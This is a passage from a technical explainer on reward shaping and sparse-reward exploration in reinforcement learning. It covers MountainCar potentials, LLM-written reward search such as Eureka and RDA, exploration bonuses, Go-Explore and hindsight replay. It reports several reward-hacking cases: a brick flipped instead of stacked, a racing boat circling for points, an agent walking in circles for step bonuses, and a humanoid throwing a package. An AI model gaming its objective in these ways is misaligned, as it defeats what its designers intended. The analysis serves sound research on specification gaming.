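If the potential never goes to zero, the agent scores highest by arriving 20 steps later at a higher speed. If it is zero only at the goal, the agent scores highest by building up energy and never arriving. Setting it to zero whenever an episode ends restores the correct ranking of outcomes, but all failures then score -200 again.

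By the theorem, shaping that follows the rule exactly changes every policy's return by the same amount, so two policies that scored the same before still score the same. A learner that compares only complete returns therefore gains nothing from it. Shaping does help a learner that updates its estimates after each step, because the learner receives the reward for gaining energy long before it learns that the reward will later be subtracted.

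*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also notes that when a task rewards only the goal, setting the potential to zero at every ending gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return. To speed up learning, its method doesn't set the potential to zero there, and so gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at true endings but not at the time limit. This makes sense if the limit is only a convenience for training and the learner still counts the value of the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. Even if it doesn't, discounting makes the leftover term small. In their tasks, which last up to 324 steps, the term is at most 4 per cent of the largest potential. In MountainCar with γ = 0.99 it is 13 per cent, so the failed car in the second row gains about 13 points and scores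 about -74. The car that reaches the goal in 110 steps again scores higher, at about -67 with zero potential at the goal.

Setting the potential to zero at true endings can also have side effects. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks has a line of lava that ends the episode. Their potentials run from -1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so falling into lava raises the potential to 0 at once. With a potential based on straight-line distance, falling in halfway to the goal earns the agent about 0.5 points, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Dying is never the best policy, because the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

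### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same number to every potential changes the individual rewards, but it doesn't change which states the designer prefers and has little or no effect on the best policy. Here are three versions of the MountainCar energy potential, with γ = 0.99 and zero potential at the goal. The last column assumes that the car arrives slowly.

| Potential at rest, from floor to goal | Shaping reward for standing still on the floor | Shaping reward for the final step |
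|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 | About -100 |
| -50 to 50 | +0.5 | About -50 |
| -100 to 0 | +1 | About 0 |

The first version imposes a large penalty when the car reaches the goal, so an untrained agent may learn to avoid reaching it. The last version has no such penalty, and its +1 for standing still cancels the default reward of -1.

Müller and Kudenko recommend this kind of cancellation. They want an agent's first experience of an action to raise its estimate if the potential goes up and lower it if the potential goes down. To achieve this, they shift all the non-terminal rewards by

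b = (1 - γ)Q₀ - r

where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r the default reward per step. For MountainCar with estimates near zero, b is 1, which means subtracting 100 from every potential.

In tests of DQN on MountainCar with a potential based on speed, b = 0 and b = 1 were the only shifts tested that reliably produced a policy that solved the task, and b = 1 gave the best policies. These results are averages over ten training runs.

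However, the shift removes the optimism that the step penalty provides, so the agent no longer explores unfamiliar states systematically and depends more on the potential being right. The shift can also interact badly with time limits. In a grid world with a step penalty, Müller and Kudenko's shift made all the potentials large and negative, and they set the potential to zero when time ran out. The agent therefore received a large reward wherever it ran out of time. Some runs got stuck returning to that place, while others learned very quickly. The problem didn't appear in their MountainCar experiment.

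No constant gives every small step a reward with the right sign. With a positive potential and γ below 1, the agent is penalised for any step that raises the potential by less than (1 - γ)/γ times its current value. In the 0-to-100 version of the energy potential, a car at 50 has to gain more than about 0.5 per step, so a correct push is penalised when the car moves slower than about 0.008, as it does near the top of every swing. With negative potentials, small losses of energy are rewarded instead. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the same improvement raises it more in better states.

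Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments suggest that the choice of constant doesn't explain every failure. In their task without lava, the agent had to find an opening in a wall. When it could see only a 5-by-5 area, it learned in all ten runs without shaping, but in three of the ten runs with a potential based on the shortest path, it went round in loops and never learned. Because the potential was negative, the agent received a small reward on every step, even for turning on the spot. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total reward than episodes that reached the goal. This looked like the cause, so the researchers added a constant that made the reward for idle steps negative. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

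### Knowing what counts as progress

The choice of potential mattered more in the lava task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two measures of distance to the goal: the straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, and the shortest safe path, which leads through the only gap. They scored each agent by its average success rate over the whole of training:

| Shaping | Agent sees 7-by-7 area | Agent sees 5-by-5 area |
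|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The straight-line potential made no clear difference to learning speed, but the shortest-path potential helped a great deal. With ten runs per condition, its advantage over no shaping was only just statistically significant for the larger view, but clearer for the smaller one. Without shaping, the agent's later failures happened mostly because it didn't find the gap, and the shortest-path potential guided it there.

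But calculating the shortest path requires a complete map, which the agent never saw. Similarly, the energy potential for MountainCar requires someone to know the car's physics and realise that energy matters more than position. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the ideal potential is closely related to the best obtainable value of each state, and that learning those values would already solve the task.

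Some methods require less knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded their MountainCar agent for increases in the largest displacement it had reached so far in training, smoothed over time, rather than in its current displacement. This potential depends on the agent's whole history, so Ng and colleagues' original theorem doesn't cover it. Lidayan and colleagues proved that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, its effect on the best policy eventually becomes negligible. PPO reached the goal sooner with this reward than without it, and the car wasn't penalized for rolling downhill. The designer still had to know that getting further up either slope was useful.

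Another approach automatically converts advice about actions, such as "move right or down", into a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second set of value estimates on the advice and used them as a potential that changed during training. In their 20-by-20 grid, the same advice that had trapped the agent in a loop sped up its learning. However, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work showed that this conversion can change the best policy.

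*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the learned values differ from the true ones by a different amount for each action. The agent then has to correct for these differences when it chooses an action. The paper instead proposes policy-invariant explicit shaping, which gradually reduces the influence of the advice to zero during training.

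An agent can also use its own value estimates as the potential. Adamczyk and colleagues tried this in 2025. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that it helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. This method seems unlikely to help an agent get its first success from a flat reward, because the agent's estimates don't yet contain any information about where the goal is.

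## How hand-written and machine-written rewards go wrong

Most shaping consists of simple bonuses for intermediate steps, such as 0.2 points for picking up a key, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the reward comes only at the goal, the agent has to finish the task to earn it, but an untrained agent may learn nothing from it. A more detailed reward lets the agent start learning at once, though it may learn the wrong thing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that every added shaping term also gives the policy something new to exploit.

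### Teaching a robot arm to stack bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 per step while the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the task. The researchers then added rewards for the earlier stages:

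| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With only the last two rewards, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the first one made it learn this much sooner, but it still didn't stack. It learned the full task only when the researchers also added rewards that grew smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second.

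The researchers ran into several failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it didn't stack the brick, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The values in the table show how this can happen. Holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, a stacked brick earns 1, and a dropped brick earns nothing. If letting go leads to either a stacked or a dropped brick, it increases the expected reward only when it succeeds more than one time in four. With the smooth rewards, holding the brick right next to its target earns up to 0.5, so letting go has to succeed more than half the time. An arm that has only just learned to carry bricks will probably succeed less often.

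*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known failure in which a robot arm was supposed to put a red brick on top of a blue one. One reward term depended on the height of the red brick's underside while the arm wasn't touching it. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down and leave it on the table, which put the underside about one brick's height above the table, as stacking would have done. The arm therefore got about the same reward from this term for flipping the brick as for stacking it, and flipping is far easier.

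Popov and colleagues mention this case only briefly and attribute it to a grasping reward measured from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a full description of the task would also require the red brick's top to be above its underside, and its underside to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are easy to leave out because they are obvious to a person.

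*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports a milder version of the same trade-off for a simulated robot hand. Rewards given only for reaching the goal mostly failed. Detailed rewards allowed one of the two learning methods to start learning, but the resulting movements often looked unnatural.

### A boat that never finished the race

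In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

The agent found a lagoon where it could steer its boat in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Completing the course would have meant leaving those targets behind and giving up the points from hitting them again.

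Krakovna and colleagues call the points for targets a shaping reward, which suggests that someone added them for training, but according to OpenAI they came with the game. They were therefore a default reward with the opposite fault to MountainCar's, because they gave the agent plenty to learn from but rewarded the wrong behaviour. Designers can introduce the same fault when they try to fix a flat reward, as happened with the circling bicycle.

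Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm can make such faults more serious, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. A reward that has produced good behaviour may therefore stop working when the designer upgrades the algorithm.

### How experts choose rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent had used trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

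The task took place in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was hungry unless it had eaten on the previous step, it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

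A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of participants added something to it. Participants tried about four reward functions each, and 53 per cent submitted one whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, -0.35 for being only thirsty and -1 for being both. The participant had ranked the situations from best to worst, as 83 per cent did at some point. But an agent with this reward can stay by the water and collect about 0.3 points per step indefinitely. If it goes to eat, it will eventually have to walk back to the water both hungry and thirsty, losing a point per step. The best policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Only about 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards add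 up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the mistakes.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works well only with the algorithm the designer used, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They trained agents on 107 of the participants' reward functions with four algorithms and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the actual task. The rankings for PPO and A2C had a correlation of 0.25, and no other pair had one above 0.13. A reward's rank with one algorithm was therefore a weak predictor of its rank with another.

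The most extreme case gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry and -0.1 for being both. In 30 further runs, agents trained with DDQN, a variant of DQN, spent about 28 steps per episode without hunger, averaged over training, compared with about three for agents trained with A2C. Changing the discount factor can also change which reward functions rank highest. Among 5,196 reward functions tested with Q-learning, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07.

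The researchers judged that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure may overstate the problem, because the threshold for "clearly" was low, at an average of four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode, and each participant's rewards had several chances to pass it. Some cases were severe, though. One participant chose a reward that scored 1,031 with DDQN over one that scored 138,092.

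All of this evidence comes from one small grid world, but it fits the earlier finding that whether a reward is flat depends on the learner as well as the task.

### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can do the trial and error instead. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the designer supplies a description of the task, the program code of the environment and a task metric, which is a score for how well a trained agent does the task. The search then runs as follows:

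1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. The system trains a separate agent with each function, using PPO.
3. It scores every agent on the task metric and keeps the function that produced the best one.
4. It gives GPT-4 that function, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

A run has five such rounds, and the researchers made five runs per task. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely even. Eureka could try 80 functions per run with the same PPO settings used in the final test, but those settings had been tuned for the human rewards. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that some of Eureka's rewards would do worse with another learner.

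The search itself can also get a flat reward. On 20 of the tasks, the metric only records success or failure. If none of the first 16 agents succeeds, they all score zero, and the system has no basis for choosing one reward function over another. The record of the separate reward terms can still help, because it may show, for example, that one term never changed. On the other nine tasks, leaving this record out lowered the average score by 28.6 per cent.

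Eureka builds only on the best function from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Later systems search more carefully. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the attempts as a tree so it can return to an earlier branch. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best functions found so far and gives the language model three jobs: inventing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs to the best one, and combining good ones.

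Chang and colleagues compared the systems on six robot tasks, using the same language model for every system. On their scale, training with a sparse reward for the task itself scores 0 and training with the human-written reward scores 1.

| Reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
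| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The second column leaves out a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human-written reward scored 0.12 on that task, while R2E scored a perfect 1.00, about eight times as much. That task accounts for most of R2E's lead. Without it, the three systems rank in the same order, but the gains over human experts are much smaller.

### Debugging a machine-written reward

Wang and colleagues studied why machine-written rewards fail. In one MiniGrid task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function that gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent could earn as much from fifty steps as the maximum reward for reaching the goal, so it walked in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time.

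The researchers' system checks for this pattern by training an agent briefly. If the return is high but the success rate is low, it warns the language model and asks for a new reward function, up to three times. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Default reward | First machine-written version | After revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8-by-8 grid) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
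| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Detailed rewards helped a lot on the first two tasks, where the agent learned little from the default reward. On the last two, where the agent already succeeded fairly often, every added reward lowered the average success rate. So a designer should measure the success rate with the default reward before replacing it.

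Results also varied greatly from one machine-written function to the next. On the first task, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five functions and five random seeds, and estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in success. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 66 to 100 per cent, but it suggests that relying on a single machine-written reward is risky.

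The evidence that the specific warnings caused the improvement is weaker. When the language model received only the success rate and average reward, its revisions reached 68.6 per cent on the first task and 11.5 per cent on the second. When it also received a general list of common mistakes, they reached 87.6 and 70.7 per cent, and the remaining gap between these results and the full system's could be due to chance. In a stricter test, three language models also had the list when writing the first version, and none of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revision. The list alone may therefore account for much of the gain.

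### Who checks the trained agent

These systems optimise at two levels. Each agent maximises the reward function it trains on, and the search keeps the function whose agent does best on the task metric. The second level is a safeguard because an agent that walks in circles for bonuses has a low success rate, so the search discards its reward function. But the search will keep any reward function that leads to a high score, however the agent achieves it, and in the basic version nobody has to watch the agent. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that people still have to define the metrics that Eureka relies on.

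An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that a metric can miss qualities people value. They taught a simulated humanoid to run, once with Eureka's usual feedback and once with written comments from a person. The humanoid trained with the comments ran slightly slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it. The researchers also judged its gait safer and more stable.

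In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case. A humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package there instead. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checked only where the package ended up.

Their own system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to analyze videos of the trained agents. It splits the instruction into steps, scores each step and selects rewards by those scores instead of the success rate. In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso on it. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the package and rewrote the reward so that pushing earned points only when both hands touched the package.

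On four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's and 0.25 for those trained on human-written rewards. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. But another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the instruction-following scores, and the researchers report no human ratings. If the two models overlook the same faults, the scores will be too high.

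Other systems leave more of the checking to models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small Eureka-style search in which GPT-6 Astra writes the rewards, compares the trained agents and chooses what to try next, with no fixed rule for choosing the best.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use no task metric, because good racing includes sportsmanship, which is hard to express as a number. Instead, a model that can interpret video compares the trained drivers in pairs and picks the best, and a person comments on that driver before the next round. Of these systems, this one involves a person most directly, though that person sees only the driver the model has chosen. The researchers report that the system can produce drivers competitive with GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players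 and whose reward took experts a long time to design. They tested it with one car on one track, and one of the researchers gave the comments.

### Removing the extra rewards

Designers can defend a detailed reward as a temporary aid. Once the agent reaches the goal reasonably often, it can learn from the goal-only reward alone, and the designer can phase out the extra terms. Behaviour that served only to collect those terms then no longer earns reward.

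If the designer removes the extra terms while the arm is still flipping bricks and has never stacked one, the reward becomes flat. The agent's success rate is therefore a better guide to when to remove the terms than the number of training steps. A learner that uses value estimates also needs time to adjust after the change, because its old estimates include rewards it will no longer receive.

The evidence for removing the extra rewards is mostly indirect. Popov and colleagues' arm learned to stack bricks from the goal-only reward when each episode began somewhere along the path of an already trained controller. Every run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, while learning from the usual starting position with detailed rewards took up to ten million. Mhammedi and Cohan's robot-hand controllers trained on the goal-only reward after a search with an extra reward had found the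 routes. Both results show that an agent can finish learning without the extra rewards if another controller or a search has already found the way to the goal. Neither study compares an agent whose extra rewards were phased out with one that kept them.

### Judging success by the original goal

A designer can also keep the detailed reward throughout training but ignore it when judging the result. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the actual task and one that serves as an adjustable training setting. Researchers can then change the second reward to suit each learner and still compare all the learners on the same task.

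The evidence for using a separate success metric is more direct. In Wang and colleagues' key-and-door task, the circling agent looked successful when judged by return alone, but its success rate showed that it wasn't. OpenAI's boat would have failed immediately if it had been tested on whether it finished the race. Eureka and its successors also select rewards by a separate metric, which is how they produce rewards that beat those written by experts.

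However, the test has to include difficult cases. In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards made the right policy optimal when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but 11 of those 25 failed in at least one harder layout. If the designer cares how the agent does the task, the test has to check that too. The thrown package reached its target, so a harder version of the same test would not have revealed the problem.

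## Remedies that leave the reward unchanged

A designer who can't find a safe extra reward can leave the default reward alone and instead change how the agent explores, what it learns from a failed episode, where its episodes begin, or which policy it starts with. Optimistic starting values and random resets are two examples.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely seen. The agent maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, as *HAC Explore* (2021) explains for one such method, so its training reward does change. But the change is temporary, because the bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. The designer also doesn't need to know where the goal is or what counts as progress.

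The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. A common choice is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1. In MountainCar, the designer could divide positions and velocities into a grid and count visits to each box. The bonuses near the valley floor would soon shrink, leaving larger ones at higher speeds and further up the slopes.

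Exact counts are of little use in an Atari game, where the same image may never appear twice. Researchers therefore estimate a "pseudo-count" from how familiar an image looks. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an experiment by Roderick and colleagues that tested DQN with a pseudo-count bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. With the usual six lives, the agent discovered around 15 rooms per run, out of 24 according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With only one life, it never left the first room.

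The difference comes from the key, which the agent has to fetch and then carry back past places it has already visited to reach a door. The key is so small on the screen that the agent treats a place as equally familiar with or without it, so the return trip earns almost no bonus. With six lives, the agent learned to avoid the trip by killing itself after taking the key, because the game then returned it to its starting position with the key still in hand.

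### Random network distillation

Pseudo-counts can also vary a great deal from one estimate to the next, according to *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) replaces them with a prediction problem. The method uses two neural networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network, f̂, trains on the observations the agent collects and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the squared error:

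b(s) = ‖f̂(s) - f(s)‖²

Suppose the target's output for some state is (0.4, -1.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, -0.8). The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After many visits the predictor's output might be (0.4, -1.1), which would reduce the bonus to 0.01. States unlike any in the training data should still produce large errors.

This was the first method trained purely from play to reach about 11,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two of the ways it can fail: the random network needs a suitable initialisation, and the bonus eventually disappears because the predictor generalises. Optimistic estimates fade in neural networks for a similar reason.

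Bonuses can also distract an agent. When researchers added random noise to every image in Montezuma's Revenge, the method's score fell to nearly zero. Every noisy image was new, so the agent could collect bonuses while standing still. In other experiments, researchers placed a television in a simulated building and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. An agent rewarded for observations it couldn't predict kept watching the television and neglected the task.

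### Holding a push for the right length of time

A designer can change how the agent chooses random actions instead of rewarding it for exploring. The simplest change is to hold each action for several steps. Nuijten and de Vries did this on an easier version of MountainCar, and their random policy reached the goal in 72 per cent of episodes.

The physics of the valley shows how long to hold a push. For small swings, the car moves like a pendulum that takes about 73 steps to go across and back. If it starts at rest on the valley floor and holds a full push for n steps, it gains

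(2 × 0.001²/ω²) × sin²(ωn/2)

units of energy, where ω = √0.0075, or about 0.087. If the car is already moving, a push may add more than this or take some energy away, but the average over left and right pushes is the same. The table compares the average gain per step with that of an agent that chooses a new push every step.

| Steps each push lasts | Average energy gain per step, relative to one-step pushes |
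|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.4 |
| 27 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 7.3 |
| 73 | About 0 |

Short random pushes mostly cancel out, but the effect of a longer push builds up while the car keeps moving the same way. A push that lasts a whole swing gains almost nothing, because the engine works with the car's motion on the way out and against it on the way back. The best length is about 27 steps. In 200 steps, an agent that chooses among the three actions at random and holds each for about 27 steps gains on average about 67 per cent of the energy needed for the climb, compared with 4 per cent if it chooses again at every step. Since these are averages, the car should gain enough energy to reach the goal in some episodes. The calculation ignores the left wall and the longer swings of a fast car.

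Noise that drifts much more slowly than the car swings, like the kind Hollenstein and colleagues tested, helps little for the same reason. Holding any single action doesn't help in a task such as Deep Sea, because the right action varies from cell to cell.

### Heavy-tailed policies

An agent with continuous actions usually draws each one from a normal distribution, so most of its actions are close to the average. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies*, propose a Cauchy distribution instead:

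π(a|s) = 1 / (πσ[1 + ((a - μ)/σ)²])

On the right, π is the usual constant, μ is the centre of the distribution and σ its width. About 20 per cent of actions drawn from this distribution fall more than 3σ from the centre, compared with 0.3 per cent for a normal distribution. The agent therefore keeps trying extreme actions even after its policy has settled on a small range.

One of their tests is a modified mountain-car task with a small reward on a low hill and a large one on a higher hill. An agent that explores too little settles for the small reward. The researchers report higher average returns than with other methods on this and their other sparse-reward tasks. Replacing the normal distribution made training unstable, so they also changed the learning algorithm to smooth its updates.

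Taking more extreme random actions doesn't help much if they still cancel each other out. In continuous MountainCar, random pushes at full throttle would gain about 68 per cent of the energy needed for the climb in 999 steps, compared with 23 per cent for pushes drawn uniformly. But they would also lose about 100 points instead of 33, which strengthens the incentive to stand still.

### Returning to promising states

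A fading bonus can disappear before the agent has finished exploring. If the agent uses up the bonus along one corridor and then wanders into another, it has no reason to go back to the place where it stopped. *Go-Explore* avoids this by keeping a record of the states it has reached. The search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a promising state from the record, for example one that it has rarely visited.
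2. It returns there without exploring on the way, usually by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. It explores from that state with random actions.
4. It adds any new states to the record, along with any better routes to old ones.

To keep the record manageable, the program groups similar states, such as game screens that look alike when shrunk to a few pixels. After the search, it uses its best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with small variations.

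On Montezuma's Revenge, earlier learning methods had averaged at most about 11,500 points. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 when it grouped states by their images alone, and 666,474 when the researchers added knowledge about the game. Its best run scored over 18 million and finished 1,441 levels. These are results from 2019, and they depend on being able to save and restore the game. (Mhammedi and Cohan's 2026 search relies on the same ability.)

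A later version of Go-Explore, in *First return, then explore*, can train a policy to return to a chosen state without saved copies. The researchers also ran into faults in the default reward. The game's score counter overflows at a million points, and the Atari software treated this as a reward of -1 million. No earlier method had scored high enough to trigger this fault. The game also has no penalty for losing a life, so the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past obstacles. It often reached the end of the level with none left, and another software fault then stopped it from moving on. The researchers corrected the first problem and ended each episode at the first death to avoid the second.

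Go-Explore can fail when it groups states poorly. If it groups a state where the agent has a key with one where it doesn't, it may discard the route that led to the key. If it treats every slightly different image as a new state, its record fills with near-duplicates.

### Treating a failure as a success elsewhere

An agent that misses its goal has still reached some other state. *Hindsight experience replay* uses the failed episode as an example of how to reach that state.

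The standard illustration is a task with k bits, all 0 at the start. The agent flips one bit per step and earns a reward only if it produces a randomly chosen pattern within k + 1 steps. Suppose the goal is 1011, but the agent flips the second and third bits and ends at 0110, so every step earns 0. The program then stores the same episode again with 0110 as the goal, and in this copy the last step earns the reward.

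The agent's value estimates, Q(s,a,g), take the goal g as an extra input. The relabelled episode therefore raises the estimate for flipping those two bits when the goal is 0110, and the agent can still learn different estimates for the goal 1011. After many such episodes, a neural network can learn to flip any bit that differs from the goal, and apply this rule to patterns it has never produced.

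An episode passes through at most k + 2 patterns of k bits, including the first, so an agent that ignores the goal succeeds with probability at most (k + 2)/2^k. For k = 40, this is about one in 26 billion. With relabelling, nearly every episode gives the agent a success to learn from.

Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, extended the idea to learners that adjust their policy directly. Such a learner can't simply change the goal, because it chose its actions while aiming for a different one. They correct for this by multiplying each reward by the ratio

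π(a|s,g) / π(a|s,g′)

for every action that led to it, where g′ is the original goal and g the new one. If the policy would have taken each of three actions half as often with the new goal, the reward counts for one eighth. These products vary so much that learning was unstable in early tests, so the researchers rescaled them across each batch, which makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased.

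In Rauber and colleagues' eight-bit test, ordinary policy-gradient learners also found excellent policies, which is understandable because the chance of success there can be as high as 4 per cent per episode. Hindsight matters more in larger tasks, and they report that it greatly reduced the experience needed across a varied set of sparse-reward environments.

The method requires a rule for checking whether any state meets any goal. It also does not work when every failed attempt has the same outcome. If a robot has never touched a block, the block is always where it started, so every relabelled goal for the block was already met before the robot moved. Failures in MountainCar are more useful, because a car that reaches x = -0.8 can learn how to get that far up the left slope, which is part of the route to the goal.

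### Starting near the goal

If a simulator can place the agent anywhere, the designer can begin training next to the goal. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe one such method, by Florensa and colleagues. The designer supplies a few states near the goal, and the program adds new states as the agent encounters them. Each episode starts from a state chosen at random from this collection. The reward stays the same, but some early episodes succeed by luck because they start near the goal. The agent first learns to finish the task from close by, then from further and further away, until it can do so from the normal starting position.

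In MountainCar, a car placed at rest at x = 0.49 reaches the goal if it pushes right five times in a row. If it misses the goal, it rolls back and crosses the valley floor at about 0.058, a speed that a random agent starting at the bottom would almost never reach. The program can add these fast-moving states to the collection too, so the agent would practise with plenty of energy before it had to learn how to build it up.

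Florensa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for finishing its task. One task was to slide a disk down a 15-centimetre peg to within 3 centimetres of the bottom, and another was to insert and turn a key. A standard policy-gradient learner made essentially no progress on either task, although its episodes started from positions all over the state space. The same learner did far better when its starting positions spread outward from the goal.

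The method needs a known goal state and a simulator that can start from chosen states. It also needs actions that the agent can undo, because the agent explores backwards from the goal. Near the end of the first level of Super Mario Bros., for example, the player jumps off a staircase that is too high to climb again. An agent that starts beside the flagpole therefore never learns the part of the level before the staircase. A designer could avoid this problem by starting the agent from states in a recorded game, as OpenAI did for Montezuma's Revenge. Mixing easier examples into a language model's training is similar, but changes the tasks instead of the starting positions.

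### Demonstrations and pretraining

An agent that starts with a better policy can learn from a reward that gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from. Usually the designer first trains a network to imitate recorded solutions, then continues training with the default reward. In Deep Sea with 50 rows, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 10^15 episodes. If imitation raises its chance of the right move to 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 190 episodes, and at 95 per cent about once in 13.

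Imitation has to raise the success rate enough for the agent to learn from the reward. It did so for Zhu and colleagues' video model on mazes, but not on FlowFree.

Chakraborty and colleagues note that good demonstrations are expensive for robots and that methods relying on them fail badly when the demonstrations are poor. They add that one earlier study produced its demonstrations by first training an agent on a dense reward. Producing demonstrations this way still requires someone to design a dense reward. Go-Explore avoids this by finding its own demonstrations.

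Pretraining on other tasks or on large text collections works similarly. It is enough by itself only if the pretrained model sometimes succeeds at the new task, and Prakash and Buvanesh's model never did on the larger graphs.

### Learning from one goal without any reward

Some recent methods give the agent an example of the goal state and no reward at all. They build on contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s,a), and the other turns a possible future state into another list, ψ(s′). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score. Training takes an action from a past episode and raises its score with a state s⁺ that the agent reached later in that episode, compared with states from other episodes. It does so by maximising

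log [exp(φ(s,a)·ψ(s⁺)) / Σ exp(φ(s,a)·ψ(sⱼ))]

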